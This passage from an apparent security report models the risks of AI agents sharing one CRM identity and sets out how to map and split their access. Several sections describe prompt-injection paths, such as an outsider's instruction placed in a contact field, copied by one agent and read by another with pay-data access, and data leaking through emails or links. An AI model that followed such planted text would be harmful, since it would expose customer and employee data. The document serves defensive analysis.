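Reconnecting also took work. Salesloft had to help each customer reconcile the data in the two systems before turning synchronisation back on, and it didn't close the incident until 29 October. Gainsight's customers had to reauthorise the connection, and Gainsight's *Salesforce Connection Restoration* (2025) records further changes to its Salesforce packages into January 2026. Gainsight (2025) expected to lose no data for one of its products because it could replay the events that Salesforce had missed. Replaying events may not make up for replies that an agent should have sent to customers during the outage.

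Fast revocation can also destroy evidence. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, quotes a complaint that Salesforce deleted the Gainsight tokens outright. This removed the records of which employees had granted Gainsight access, making it harder for customers to start their own investigations.

Suppliers of connectors made for AI agents face the same problem. Composio, one such supplier, had a security incident in May 2026. Mintlify (2026), a Composio customer that hosts software documentation, disabled the features that depended on Composio, revoked all its own Composio credentials and tried to revoke its customers' credentials too. It then ended its existing Composio integrations and began looking for a safer way to restore the features.

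## How sharing changes the probability and size of a loss

Simple probability gives a rough estimate of how much risk a company adds by giving five agents one shared connection instead of five separate ones. The estimate covers both an attacker who gets in through one agent and a connector fault that affects all five. The probabilities below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for agents like these, so the comparisons are more useful than the individual figures.

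### From one agent to the connection

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of compromising any given agent within a year, and that success against one agent doesn't change the odds against another. The attacker fails against all n agents with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five agents and p = 5%, the chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is 22.6%. If the compromised agent has a general search tool, the attacker can use the shared connection to reach everything the service identity can open. The yearly chance of a compromise rises to 40% with ten agents and 64% with twenty.

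In practice, some agents are easier to compromise than others. If agent i has its own probability pᵢ, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose four carefully configured agents each have a 1% chance of compromise and a careless one has a 20% chance. The connection's risk is then 23.2%. Lowering the careless agent's chance to 1% would reduce that risk to 4.9%, whereas making the other four perfectly secure would reduce it only to 20%.

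### How much the attacker can open

Expected exposure is the probability of a compromise multiplied by the number of fields it opens. On the shared connection that is 0.226 × 30, or about 6.8 fields a year. This is a long-run average. Most years have no compromise, but when one happens the attacker can open all 30 fields.

With separate access, a compromised agent exposes only the fields it needs. The five agents' needs add up to 43 fields, so expected exposure is at most 0.05 × 43 = 2.15 fields. The exact figure is 2.11, because some agents need the same fields, and compromising two of those agents exposes the fields they have in common only once. Sharing therefore roughly triples expected exposure in this example.

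Sharing makes a larger difference to the most sensitive data. Only the commission agent needs pay fields, so an attacker has a 5% chance of reaching them if each agent has separate access. On the shared connection, the chance is 22.6%. To open all 30 fields with separate access, the attacker would have to compromise all five agents in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

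These results depend on the assumption that agents fail independently. Agents with the same builder or model may have the same weakness, so an attacker who defeats one is more likely to defeat the others. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves a general result about this kind of dependence, using the steps of an agent's task. When failures tend to occur together, it is less likely that at least one step fails and more likely that all of them do, but the expected number of failures stays the same.

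In the extreme case, the five agents would always be compromised together. An attacker would then have a 5% chance of opening all 30 fields under either arrangement, an expected exposure of 1.5 fields, so separate access would bring no benefit. Under the formula, sharing is therefore most disadvantageous when the agents' weaknesses are unrelated.

### From the connector to every agent

For faults that start at the connector, the important quantity is the chance that all five agents fail together. Reliability engineers estimate such chances with the beta-factor model. Each unit fails with probability q, and a share β of that probability comes from a cause that disables every unit at once. The rest comes from causes that affect units separately. The probability that all n units fail is then approximately

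βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose each of five agents has a 2% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, all five fail on the same day with probability 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion, about once in 850,000 years. If 10% of each agent's failures come from a cause shared by all of them (β = 0.1), the probability is about 0.2%, or once in 500 days. Almost all of that comes from the shared cause, so the result would be nearly the same with fifty agents. Even with β = 0.01, the probability is about 0.02%, more than 60,000 times higher than if the failures were independent.

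With or without sharing, the company can expect an average of 0.1 agent failures a day. Sharing slightly lowers the chance that at least one agent fails, from 9.6% to 8.9%. But it can also make all five agents fail together, and a support team that can manage without one agent for a day may have no plan for losing all five.

Engineers developed this kind of model for redundant equipment, such as several pumps in a plant that needs only one. The five agents do different jobs and can't replace each other, so the company has a problem when even one fails. β therefore mainly describes how often the company has one large problem instead of several separate ones.

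### What the model leaves out

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every unit whenever it occurs, but real causes often disable only some units. For example, a renamed deal field would affect the renewal-forecast and commission agents but not the support-reply agent.

The alpha-factor model allows for this by estimating a separate share for failures of exactly two units, exactly three, and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how American nuclear regulators use it. Their database contains 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, of which only 69 were complete failures. A model limited to complete failures would miss the other 83%.

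Neither model estimates the damage from losing particular agents. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) shows that two systems with the same number of failed components can have very different remaining lives, depending on which components failed. Similarly, a company that loses both its support-reply agent and its data-cleaning agent may have trouble only from losing the first.

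The model also leaves out silent errors unless the company counts them as failures. If the connector returns plausible but wrong data, all five agents keep running, so an estimate of q based on outages would be too low.

A company may not need β for a shared part it already knows about. Ma and colleagues say that when one digital controller operates several components, analysts should include that dependence directly in their model of the plant. A shared connector creates the same kind of dependence. If the connector fails on 0.2% of days in the company's outage log, then all five agents fail on at least 0.2% of days. The company would need β only for common causes it hasn't identified, such as a mistake that one builder made in several agents.

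### Why nobody knows β for agents

Estimating β requires many recorded failures, including enough common-cause ones. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about common-cause failures. The nuclear industry still has difficulty estimating β after decades of collecting such data. Its recorded events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which is good for safety but makes β harder to estimate.

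Figures for one type of equipment also fit other types poorly. In Ma and colleagues' nuclear data, the starting estimates for strainers are two to three times the generic values, while those for pumps are 40% to 70% below them. A value borrowed from electronics could be even further off for AI agents.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to AI agents that audit other agents. It lists the components that two agents may share, including the model, the tools and connectors, the safety filters and the host computer. Each shared component makes the auditor more likely to miss the same fault as the agent it checks. For example, an auditor that reads records through the same connector inherits that connector's faults.

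One estimate of β comes from an earlier experiment in which nine language models from seven families judged other models' output. The nine gave only about as much information as two independent judges. If each judge misses 10% of faults, this implies a β of about 0.46. The expected β under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, is 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of diverse design.

The value of 0.46 is a weak guide to the five-agent company. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe applying their results to audits as indicative, because the models judged text and did not carry out audits. Under less restrictive assumptions, the experiment gives only an upper limit. It also concerns errors of judgement, whereas a connector fault is an outage or a data error. The β of 0.1 used above lies between these two sets of values, but neither set establishes that it is right.

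Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, came closer to a direct measurement. They had three different models read saved web pages about nine chemicals and list the official hazard statements, then combined the answers by majority vote. If the models' errors had been independent, the two weaker models should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, each model's failures were concentrated on one or a few chemicals, so there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap anyway.

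The vote failed once, and this was the experiment's only combined failure. A lost connection caused a service error that removed one model's answer, and one of the remaining two models omitted a hazard statement. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed their common-cause values and leave estimating them from data to future work.

The counts needed to start estimating how sharing affects losses are missing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, lists the share of agents that use the same tools and data sources among the figures that nobody systematically tracks.

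### When sharing could be the better choice

A shared connection is easier to manage because administrators have one credential to replace, one set of permissions to review and one stream of calls to watch. With five accounts, they may forget one, and an old unused credential can give an attacker a way in, as in the Klue theft. The time they save on setup could also go into better monitoring.

These advantages would have to be large to make up for the greater exposure. Shared access matches separate access on expected exposure when

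30 × (1 − (1 − p)⁵) = 2.15

The solution is p ≈ 1.5%, so central controls would have to cut each agent's yearly chance of compromise by about 70%, while the separately connected agents stayed at 5%.

When the probabilities are small, the shared agents' p must be lower than the separate agents' p multiplied by a factor of roughly the sum of the agents' needs divided by n times the shared access. Here that factor is 43 ÷ (5 × 30), or 0.29. If all the agents need the same fields, the factor is 1 and sharing has no such penalty. The more their needs differ, the further the central controls have to lower p.

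Even at the break-even point, the losses are distributed differently:

| | Separate, p = 5% | Shared, p = 5% | Shared, p ≈ 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one compromise in a year | 22.6% | 22.6% | 7.2% |
| Expected fields exposed | At most 2.15 | 6.8 | 2.15 |
| Chance that an attacker can open pay fields | 5% | 22.6% | 7.2% |
| Chance that an attacker can open all 30 fields | 3 in 10 million | 22.6% | 7.2% |
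| Fields open in a 1-in-100-year loss | 17 | 30 | 30 |

The last row gives the largest number of fields that an attacker has at least a 1% chance of opening in a year. Central controls that equalise the averages leave this figure at 30, and they would have to cut p below 0.2% to reduce it. To match separate access on pay fields alone, they would need a p of about 1.0%.

A company that can absorb many small losses but not one large one should give more weight to the last two rows than to the average. Insurers use similar measures. Trout and colleagues want models of AI catastrophes to include estimates of 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year losses.

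Central controls could also help by making each incident smaller. If faster detection and revocation reduced the amount an attacker takes by about two-thirds, the average loss from shared access would again match that from separate access, even with p at 5%. That may be easier than cutting compromises by 70%, because an attacker who wants a whole database usually needs time to copy it.

But the shared account makes detection harder, because the CRM's log doesn't show which agent requested pay fields. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list shared credentials as one reason investigators can't trace an agent's action to the person or team accountable for it. They advise against running agents on shared credentials.

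Many of the advantages come from sharing the connector's software, not the account. If five identities use the same connector, the company still installs each patch once and can monitor all the calls in one place. The company's controls would lower p for the separate identities too, and the shared account would remain about three times as exposed. The strongest remaining argument for the shared account is that it takes less work to run, which could be decisive for a company with too few administrators to manage five accounts properly.

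### Single points of failure, correlation and interaction

Insurers worry about accumulation risk, the chance that many policyholders suffer losses together. Trout and colleagues sort its causes for AI agents into three kinds, which also apply to several agents in one company:

- **Single point of failure:** many agents depend on one thing, and it breaks. Their examples include cloud providers, model providers and widely used applications, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, where one flaw could leak customer data.
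- **Correlation:** an outside event affects agents that don't depend on each other. Examples are a weakness in MCP, a malicious prompt that works on many models, or a court ruling that increases liability for everybody who uses agents.
- **Systemic interaction:** agents affect each other, and the combined behaviour causes a loss that none of them would have caused alone.

In the five-agent company, the shared service identity is a single point of failure, which giving each agent its own identity would remove. The agents' failures would still be correlated if all five used connectors with the same MCP flaw. Interactions between agents could also still cause losses, such as when the data-cleaning agent's mistaken edits lead the commission agent to credit the wrong people.

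The boundaries are partly a matter of choice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which the insurance report uses for systemic interaction, puts both correlated failures of similar agents and errors that spread from agent to agent under network effects. The insurers separate the two, which is more useful here because it helps show whether splitting the connection would prevent a loss.

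Trout and colleagues also give reasons not to exaggerate these risks. Insurers currently limit their own losses by excluding some large outages and capping policies in the tens of millions of dollars. Researchers found most of the known flaws before anyone exploited them at scale. The technology also changes so fast that many weaknesses disappear within months, but software updates don't remove a service identity's excess permissions.

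### Shared models are a separate cause

Agents built on the same or similar models have similar weaknesses, so they can also fail together on the same inputs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this monoculture collapse. It could happen even in a company where every agent has its own account and data.

Different models can have similar weaknesses too. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites a study of over 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement may be due to chance if the questions had only a few possible answers. Even so, the finding suggests that models bought from several suppliers are less independent than a buyer might expect.

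Using different models doesn't remove the risk created by shared access. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of agents that vote on whether to approve an action. It calculates the smallest number of upstream faults that could reach enough voters to approve the action. That number is one for three different models that read the same corrupted data source. It is two for three copies of one model that read separate sources, if two votes are enough for approval and faults in the model itself aren't counted. Adding voters without requiring more votes can't raise the number. These mathematical results assume a complete list of possible faults, but a company may not know that two of its data services draw on the same database.

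Sharing a model also changes how much shared access adds to expected exposure. Suppose, using the value from the experiment with judges, that a weakness common to all five agents accounts for 46% of each agent's 5% chance of compromise. Expected exposure would be about 4.5 fields with shared access and 1.8 with separate access. Sharing access would multiply exposure by about 2.5, compared with 3.2 when the agents' weaknesses are independent. Separate access would still reduce exposure, but one successful attack could work against several identities.

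That calculation probably overstates how often one attack would compromise all five agents. An attacker who finds wording that defeats the model still has to get each agent to read it, which is harder when the agents don't all read the same records.

The remedies for outages differ as well. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, but most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A company can therefore often switch models quickly, but it usually has only one CRM with current customer records. If agents can't reach that CRM, a backup model would be of little use.

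## How to map the access that agents share

To estimate its exposure, a company must know which agents use which identities and what each identity can open. It usually has to gather this information from the agents' platforms, its identity system and the CRM. A security team can gather it in four steps, check the result against the logs and join everything in a graph. The steps are the same on any platform. Microsoft's tools are a useful example because Microsoft documents both what they cover and what they leave out.

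### List every agent

No single list of agents is complete, so the team needs two. Microsoft's *Power Platform inventory* covers every agent, including unpublished drafts, that employees have built in Copilot Studio or in Agent Builder, a simpler tool in Microsoft 365. It omits agents that Microsoft or another supplier built and agents that employees made with other Microsoft tools. Those appear in the Microsoft 365 admin center, which omits drafts, so the two counts differ.

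Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, provides a third list, the AgentsInfo table, which security staff can search with written queries in what Microsoft calls advanced hunting. According to Microsoft, the table gives each agent's owners, tools, triggers, permissions and connected agents, along with its MCP servers and their credential settings. It holds several snapshots of each agent, so a query has to select the latest one.

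Microsoft also publishes ready-made queries for its ten common misconfigurations. These are the most useful for mapping shared access:

| Query | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Published Dormant (30d) | Published agents with no recent use |
| Unpublished Unmodified (30d) | Drafts that nobody has changed recently |
| Orphaned Agents with Disabled Owners | Agents whose owner's account no longer works |
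| Published Agents with Author Authentication | Agents that run on maker credentials |
| MCP Tool with Maker Credentials | MCP tools that act as the person who built the agent |
| Hardcoded Credentials in Topics or Actions | Passwords and keys in an agent's definition |
| No Authentication Required | Agents that anyone can use without signing in |
| Sending email to AI-controlled input values | Agents whose model can choose the recipient |
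| Sending email to external mailboxes | Agents that send email outside the company |

Since 1 July 2026, a company has needed a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents, to use Defender's agent features. The advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that this increases costs. Microsoft also replaced the table that the older queries searched, so security staff must rewrite any saved copies of those queries. Microsoft says agents on other suppliers' clouds appear only if an administrator connects them through a separate feature called registry sync.

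Companies without these tools, and companies whose agents run elsewhere, can start from the lists of OAuth grants in their CRM, email and file storage. Markovic reports that Nudge Security found at least one integration with Anthropic in 74% of the organisations it monitors and at least one with OpenAI in 67%. Most were OAuth grants, and the data passes directly between cloud services without crossing the company's network, so the grant list is a better place to look than a network monitor. But a grant identifies the application that holds it, not the agents inside. One grant to an automation tool could serve one agent or thirty. Pasted API keys don't appear in a grant list.

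Agents with their own identities are easier to find. The Entra admin center has a page that lists them with their owners and sponsors, the people accountable for each agent's purpose. Microsoft says that Microsoft Graph queries can't return agent identities alone, so a team that wants the same list through Graph has to pick out the agent identities itself.

An agent with a named owner may still have nobody looking after it. In the Power Platform inventory, the owner column for flows shows who created the flow and doesn't change when somebody else takes over. According to Microsoft, when an agent's sponsor leaves the company, Entra makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor, who may know nothing about the agent. The team should ask each listed owner whether the agent is still in use and what it is for.

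### Dormant agents

Dormant agents may make up most of the list. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, but they kept their credentials and connections.

About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start if they received an unsigned webhook, a web request that carries no proof of who sent it. If "dormant" refers to the 60-day group, almost one in five enabled agents was unused and could be started from outside. Across all agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, and 19% used non-expiring keys or tokens stored in their configuration.

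Some of the 76% were probably healthy. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 91 days, so it would count as dormant a third of the time under a 60-day limit and two-thirds of the time under Microsoft's 30-day query. Quarterly schedules can't explain the 44% that had been idle for half a year, although annual tasks could explain a few of those. One security company's customers made up the sample, and they may not be typical. Even so, a team that maps only busy agents would probably miss a large share of the credentials.

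### Trace each tool to an account

Next, the team works out which account each tool uses. For each connector operation in a Copilot Studio agent, the inventory's connectionProvider field is "User" if the person talking to the agent supplies the credentials and "Maker" if the builder set up the connection. For "Maker" connections, the connectionIdSharedByMaker field gives the connection's ID, according to Microsoft. Agents with the same ID share a connection. If the example company had built its agents in Copilot Studio, sorting by this ID would put all five together.

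Agents with different connection IDs can still share access, however. A sales manager who builds three agents might create a separate connection for each and sign in to all three as herself. The IDs would differ, but the CRM would treat all three agents as her. The inventory doesn't list the account behind each connection, so the team has to look it up and group the agents by account.

The connector fields are still in preview and have other gaps:

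- They describe the published version of an agent, so a tool that a maker has added to a newer draft does not appear yet.
- They show at most 200 connectors per agent. If an agent has more, the inventory shows a random 200, and only a separate count reveals that some are missing.
- They omit agents from the first version of Copilot Studio, which administrators can find on another page.

An agent can also reach the CRM through a flow, which may use a different connection from the agent's own tools. The Power Platform inventory lists connectors for flows and ordinary apps too. The team should include both in the map, because revoking a credential would also stop any app or flow that depends on it.

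For MCP tools, Defender's table describes the credentials the agent uses to connect to the server. The server may use a different account in the CRM, and the team has to ask whoever runs the server which account it uses. Agents that contain the same pasted key share an identity, even if they run on different platforms.

An agent created from an Entra blueprint needs two entries on the map, one for the agent's identity and one for the blueprint. The blueprint needs its own entry because its credential works for all agents created from it.

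### List what each identity can open

The team works mainly from the CRM's permission settings, recording which types of record each account can open, which fields it can read, which fields it can change and whether it can delete anything. In Salesforce, the team also has to check for actions that run in system mode, since these can return data that the account's permissions would block.

Entra needs extra work because an agent's own entry doesn't show its inherited permissions. The team can work them out in three ways.

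Microsoft explains that its command-line check, query-entra inheritance, tests whether inheritance is set to "all allowed" for each API on a blueprint and whether an administrator has granted the blueprint principal any permissions. The check is meant to confirm that agents will receive the permissions they need. An "OK" result therefore means that permissions are reaching every agent under the blueprint, which may be what a security team is worried about.

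EntraFalcon, a free tool, does more of the analysis. It lists blueprints, agent identities and agents' user accounts, including inherited permissions, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). It rates about 80 API permissions by the harm they could do and runs 17 checks on agents, including one for inactive identities. It also reports group memberships and administrative roles, which can give an agent access that a list of API permissions would not show. Compass Security bases its account of Entra on about two weeks of research and warns that the product is changing quickly.

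The most direct evidence of an agent's access is a token that Entra has issued to it. According to Microsoft, the part of the token called scp lists the permissions the agent uses on behalf of a person, and the part called roles lists those it uses on its own behalf. The token also contains the IDs of the agent and its blueprint, as Microsoft's list of token contents shows. But each token is for one API, so the team needs a token for every API the agent uses. A token also can't show which fields a CRM account can read, because that depends on settings in the CRM.

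### Record outside text and ways out

The team then marks each agent that reads text from outsiders and each agent that can send data out. The inventory and Defender's table help identify the first group by showing which agents search the web, which require no sign-in, and what triggers each agent, such as an incoming email.

They don't show which CRM fields contain text written by outsiders. An agent that never touches email or the web can still read an outsider's instruction in a lead's description field. The team has to go through the fields from the previous step and mark those that an outsider can fill in, including web-form text, support case bodies and any contact details that customers can edit.

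Data can leave through an agent's emails, its web requests, or the images and links in its answers. The queries in the table find agents that send email, and other queries in the same set find some kinds of web request, but none covers images and links. A cautious team would assume that any agent whose answers appear in a browser or chat application can leak data through them, unless testing has shown that it can't.

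Many agents will probably have access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send data out. An assessment of 100 commercial and public agents found this combination to be the default, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). A yes-or-no check for it would then mark nearly every agent as dangerous, so the team also needs to know how much each identity can access.

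### What the logs can and can't confirm

Logs can show which permissions agents actually use and reveal agents that are missing from the lists. Their main weakness is that they often record an agent's work under the name of an employee or a shared account.

An investigator who sees that the shared account read pay fields at 3 a.m. can check the agent platform's records to see which agents were running then. This works if only one agent was active. If the lead-ranking and commission agents were both running, the investigator can't tell from the times alone which one read the fields. The records also can't identify a thief who called the CRM directly with a stolen credential, because no agent would have been involved.

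Entra's logs are better for agents with their own identities. An agentType value shows whether an event involved an agent identity, a blueprint or an agent's user account, and a blueprintId links the agent to its blueprint. But Microsoft says agents' sign-ins can appear in any of four sign-in logs, so searching only one may miss some. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that a company's existing alert rules don't recognise the new values until staff update the rules.

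A sign-in log records that an agent got access to a service, but not which customer's record it opened. To find that out, the team needs the CRM's log, which may not identify the agent. Microsoft explains that Entra puts markers in its tokens so that the receiving system can attribute a call to an agent even after the call passes through other software. But if the connector then signs in to the CRM with a shared account, the CRM never receives the markers. So if an agent doesn't appear in the logs, that is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

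### Join the records in a graph

The team can now draw a graph with a point for each agent, identity and field. Lines connect each agent to the identities it uses, and each identity to the fields it can read or change. A spreadsheet with one row for each connection works just as well for a small company.

Three results matter for each identity: how many agents use it, how many fields it reaches, and whether its agents together can read outside text, access private data and send data out. The third has to cover the agents as a group because one agent can copy a planted instruction into a record that another agent reads.

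The results for the five-agent company, before and after it separates the agents, would look like this:

| Identity | Agents | Fields it reaches | Full combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account | 5 | 30 | Yes, with pay data |
| Lead ranking | 1 | 6 | Yes, with leads |
| Support reply | 1 | 10 | Yes, with cases and contacts |
| Renewal forecast | 1 | 8 | Only if outside text reaches accounts or deals |
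| Commission | 1 | 7 | Only if outside text reaches accounts, deals or pay |
| Data cleaning | 1 | 12 | Yes, if customers can edit contact details |

The lead-ranking and support-reply agents keep the combination even with separate access, because their jobs require them to read outsiders' text. For the renewal-forecast and commission agents, that depends on whether another agent can expose them to outside text.

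### Parisel's influence graph

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to find such paths between agents. He argues that checking each agent's permissions separately is not enough, because one agent can influence how another uses its permissions.

In Parisel's graph, each agent is a point, and an arc is an arrow from one agent to another. An arc runs from agent U to agent V if both of these conditions hold:

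- U can write something that V can read, or the two agents can communicate directly.
- The influence potential from U to V, written Φ(U → V), is at least as large as a threshold θ (theta) that the company chooses.

The influence potential measures how far apart in the company the two agents' powers lie. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments or systems below it and individual resources at the bottom. The distance between two different resources a and b is

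d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that contains both resources, counting the top as 0, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Two resources in the same small department are much closer than two that share only the company. If F stays the same, each extra level they share divides the distance by four.

When the agents interact through a shared resource, Φ(U → V) is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. When they can communicate directly, Parisel compares everything the two agents can do, including what U can read and what V can write.

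The distance from a resource to itself is zero, so if a company treats its CRM as one resource and its agents use nothing else, every influence potential is zero. Arcs then appear only if the threshold is also zero. A threshold of zero is the safest setting for a first map because it keeps every path.

#### The five agents

With θ at zero, the example company's shared account produces the largest possible graph. All five agents can read and write contacts and accounts, so each agent has an arc to each of the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 arcs.

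If each agent has its own access, only data cleaning can write to the CRM. It writes contacts, which support reply reads, and accounts, which renewal forecast and commission read, so it has an arc to each of these three agents. Lead ranking reads only leads, which no agent writes, so it has no arcs. The graph has 3 arcs instead of 20.

A higher threshold can help to rank the arcs. Suppose the company puts each type of record directly below the CRM in the tree, and the CRM directly below the company. Any two types then have D = 1. If pay data has a sensitivity factor of 1.75 and everything else has a factor of 1, the distance from accounts to pay is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Distances that don't involve pay are 1/8, or about 0.13. A threshold of 0.2 then keeps only arcs that involve an agent with access to pay data:

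| Arrangement | Arcs at θ = 0 | Arcs at θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents on one read-write account | 20 | 20 |
| Data cleaning on its own account, the other four on one read-only account | 4 | 4 |
| Separate access for each agent | 3 | 1 |
| Separate access, but all five agents can call each other | 20 | 8 |

With separate access, only one arc remains at the higher threshold, from the data cleaning agent to the commission agent. It shows a path that a list of permissions would not. A customer could put an instruction in her contact details, the data cleaning agent could copy it into an account record, and the commission agent, which can access pay data, could read it there. Whether this would work depends on which two account fields the commission agent reads, since an instruction fits easily in a free-text note but not in a date.

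The last row shows that direct communication between agents can undo much of the benefit of separate accounts. Parisel treats every channel between agents as two-way, even if one agent only assigns tasks and the other only carries them out, because the reply can also contain a planted instruction. ServiceNow's default of letting agents recruit one another would therefore restore all 20 arcs in this example, although each agent would still have its own permissions. In practice, some of the agents Arrakis examined could pass a task to another agent that ran on its own credentials.

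Parisel also adds up what an agent might affect through others, which he calls its effective autonomy. With separate access and θ at zero, the data cleaning agent has permissions for 12 fields, but the agents it can influence bring the total to 24, everything except the six lead fields. A bad edit or planted instruction could affect agents that can read the other 12 fields, even though data cleaning can't read them itself.

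#### What the influence graph misses

Parisel's method is a static theory, and nobody has validated it in the field. He applies it to an invented company with ten agents and leaves two important questions to future work: how to set the threshold, and how many of the flagged paths are real. An arc means influence is possible, not that data has ever travelled that way. The method also doesn't account for timing or approvals, so it would draw the same arc even if a person checked every edit before another agent could read it.

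A more serious gap for shared accounts is that the influence graph has no arc between two agents that only read. In the table's second row, moving data cleaning to its own account cuts the arcs from 20 to 4, but the lead-ranking agent can still read pay data through the read-only account, which has to cover 26 fields. The team therefore needs to count the agents and fields for each identity as well as use the graph.

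The graph is most useful as a list of questions for the agents' owners. Parisel requires the company to keep a list of permitted pairs and treat any other arc as a violation. A team can ask the owners about 3 arcs in an afternoon, but with 20, it would probably do better to split the account first.

### What to fix first

The finished map may contain hundreds of problems. Microsoft's checklist begins by confirming with the owner that a risky setting is unintentional, which is sensible because some agents really are meant for the public. After that, a reasonable order for shared access is:

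1. Quarantine agents that have no owner or no recent use, beginning with those an outsider can start. This disrupts few people and makes the rest of the map smaller. The team should keep a quarantined agent long enough to find out whether it does a quarterly or annual job, and then delete it and revoke any credential that nothing else uses.
2. Correct the weakest settings on the widest identities. An agent that needs no sign-in or lets its model choose email recipients is more urgent on an account that opens 30 fields than on one that opens six. These changes often take minutes, and fixing one careless agent can remove most of a connection's risk.
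3. Move agents that read outside text off accounts that can open sensitive data. In the example company, these are lead ranking and support reply. The administrator can then remove leads and cases from the shared account, which leaves it with 18 fields instead of 30.
4. Separate agents that write from agents that only read. Moving data cleaning next would leave only renewal forecast and commission on the shared account, and neither of them needs to change records.
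5. Remove the permissions that no remaining agent needs, and replace maker credentials and pasted keys, again starting with the accounts that reach the most.

The third and fourth steps take the most work because someone has to create new accounts and test that each agent still does its job. If the team has time to move only one agent, the support reply agent in the example is a strong candidate because it reads customers' text and can also send email.

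The map goes out of date as soon as somebody adds a tool or a permission. Changes to Copilot Studio agents typically appear in the inventory within 20 minutes, so a daily query can find a new agent that uses an existing connection. Changes to the CRM account's permissions need a separate check, because giving the shared account access to a pay field would not change any agent's entry in the inventory.

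## Giving each agent its own, narrower access

A company can replace a shared identity by giving each agent its own account, having agents use the signed-in user's access, or granting access for one task at a time. Many companies will need a mixture, because some agents work for a signed-in employee and others run unattended.

### One account for each agent

In the example company, the administrator would create five CRM accounts and give each one access to only the fields its agent needs. An attacker who took control of the lead-ranking agent could then open 6 fields instead of 30, and couldn't change anything in the CRM because that agent doesn't need to edit records. Even the data-cleaning agent, which needs the most access, would expose only 12 fields.

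Separate accounts also help after something goes wrong. The administrator can see in the CRM's log which agent read the pay fields, and she can revoke a stolen credential or retire an agent without affecting the other four.

Agents that do the same job can keep sharing an account. Grouping agents with similar jobs is a compromise. The renewal-forecast and commission agents together need 10 fields, so a joint account would give the renewal-forecast agent only two it doesn't need. But those two are the pay fields, which is a good reason to give these two agents separate accounts as well.

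A narrow account doesn't protect an agent from false records, a connector bug or a CRM outage. It also doesn't limit actions that ignore the account's permissions, such as Salesforce flows that run in system mode, so the administrator has to check each agent's actions when she creates its account.

### Separate accounts that depend on one credential

Five identities are only partly separate if one credential can sign in as any of them, as it can for agents created from the same Entra blueprint. The number of fields an attacker can open then depends on what he has compromised:

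| Arrangement | Attacker controls the lead-ranking agent | Attacker steals the credential it uses |
|---|---|---|
| One shared account | 30 | 30 |
| Five identities, one blueprint credential | 6 | 30 |
| Five identities, each with its own credential | 6 | 6 |

The table assumes that the CRM accepts Entra identities and that the lead-ranking agent has a general search tool. The company could reduce the risk in the middle row by creating the commission agent from a separate blueprint. The other blueprint's credential would then give access to 28 fields, but not the two pay fields.

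Separate credentials give less protection if the connector keeps them all in one store. A thief who copied the whole store, as the Drift thieves did, would again have access to all 30 fields.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a client to record which authorization server issued each credential and not to use that credential with any other server. This helps keep a credential for one service from reaching another, but it doesn't stop several agents from using the same credential at the same service.

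### Exchanging a sign-in for a token

When a support clerk asks the support-reply agent a question, the agent could use her access instead of its own. It can get that access through OAuth token exchange, in which software trades one token for another that works elsewhere. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a version called Cross App Access, which relies on the company's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in to their applications.

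If the CRM supported it, the clerk's request would work like this:

1. The clerk signs in to the agent's application through the identity provider. The application receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application sends the assertion back to the identity provider and asks for access to the CRM. The request names the CRM's authorization server and can list the scopes it needs.
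3. The identity provider checks that the assertion was meant for this application and applies the administrator's policy. It can refuse the request or approve fewer scopes. If it approves, it returns a signed grant that identifies the clerk, the application and the CRM's authorization server.
4. The application presents the grant to the CRM's authorization server, which finds the clerk's CRM account, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
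5. The application calls the CRM with that token, and the CRM applies the clerk's permissions.

The grant is short-lived. The one in the draft's example expires after 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

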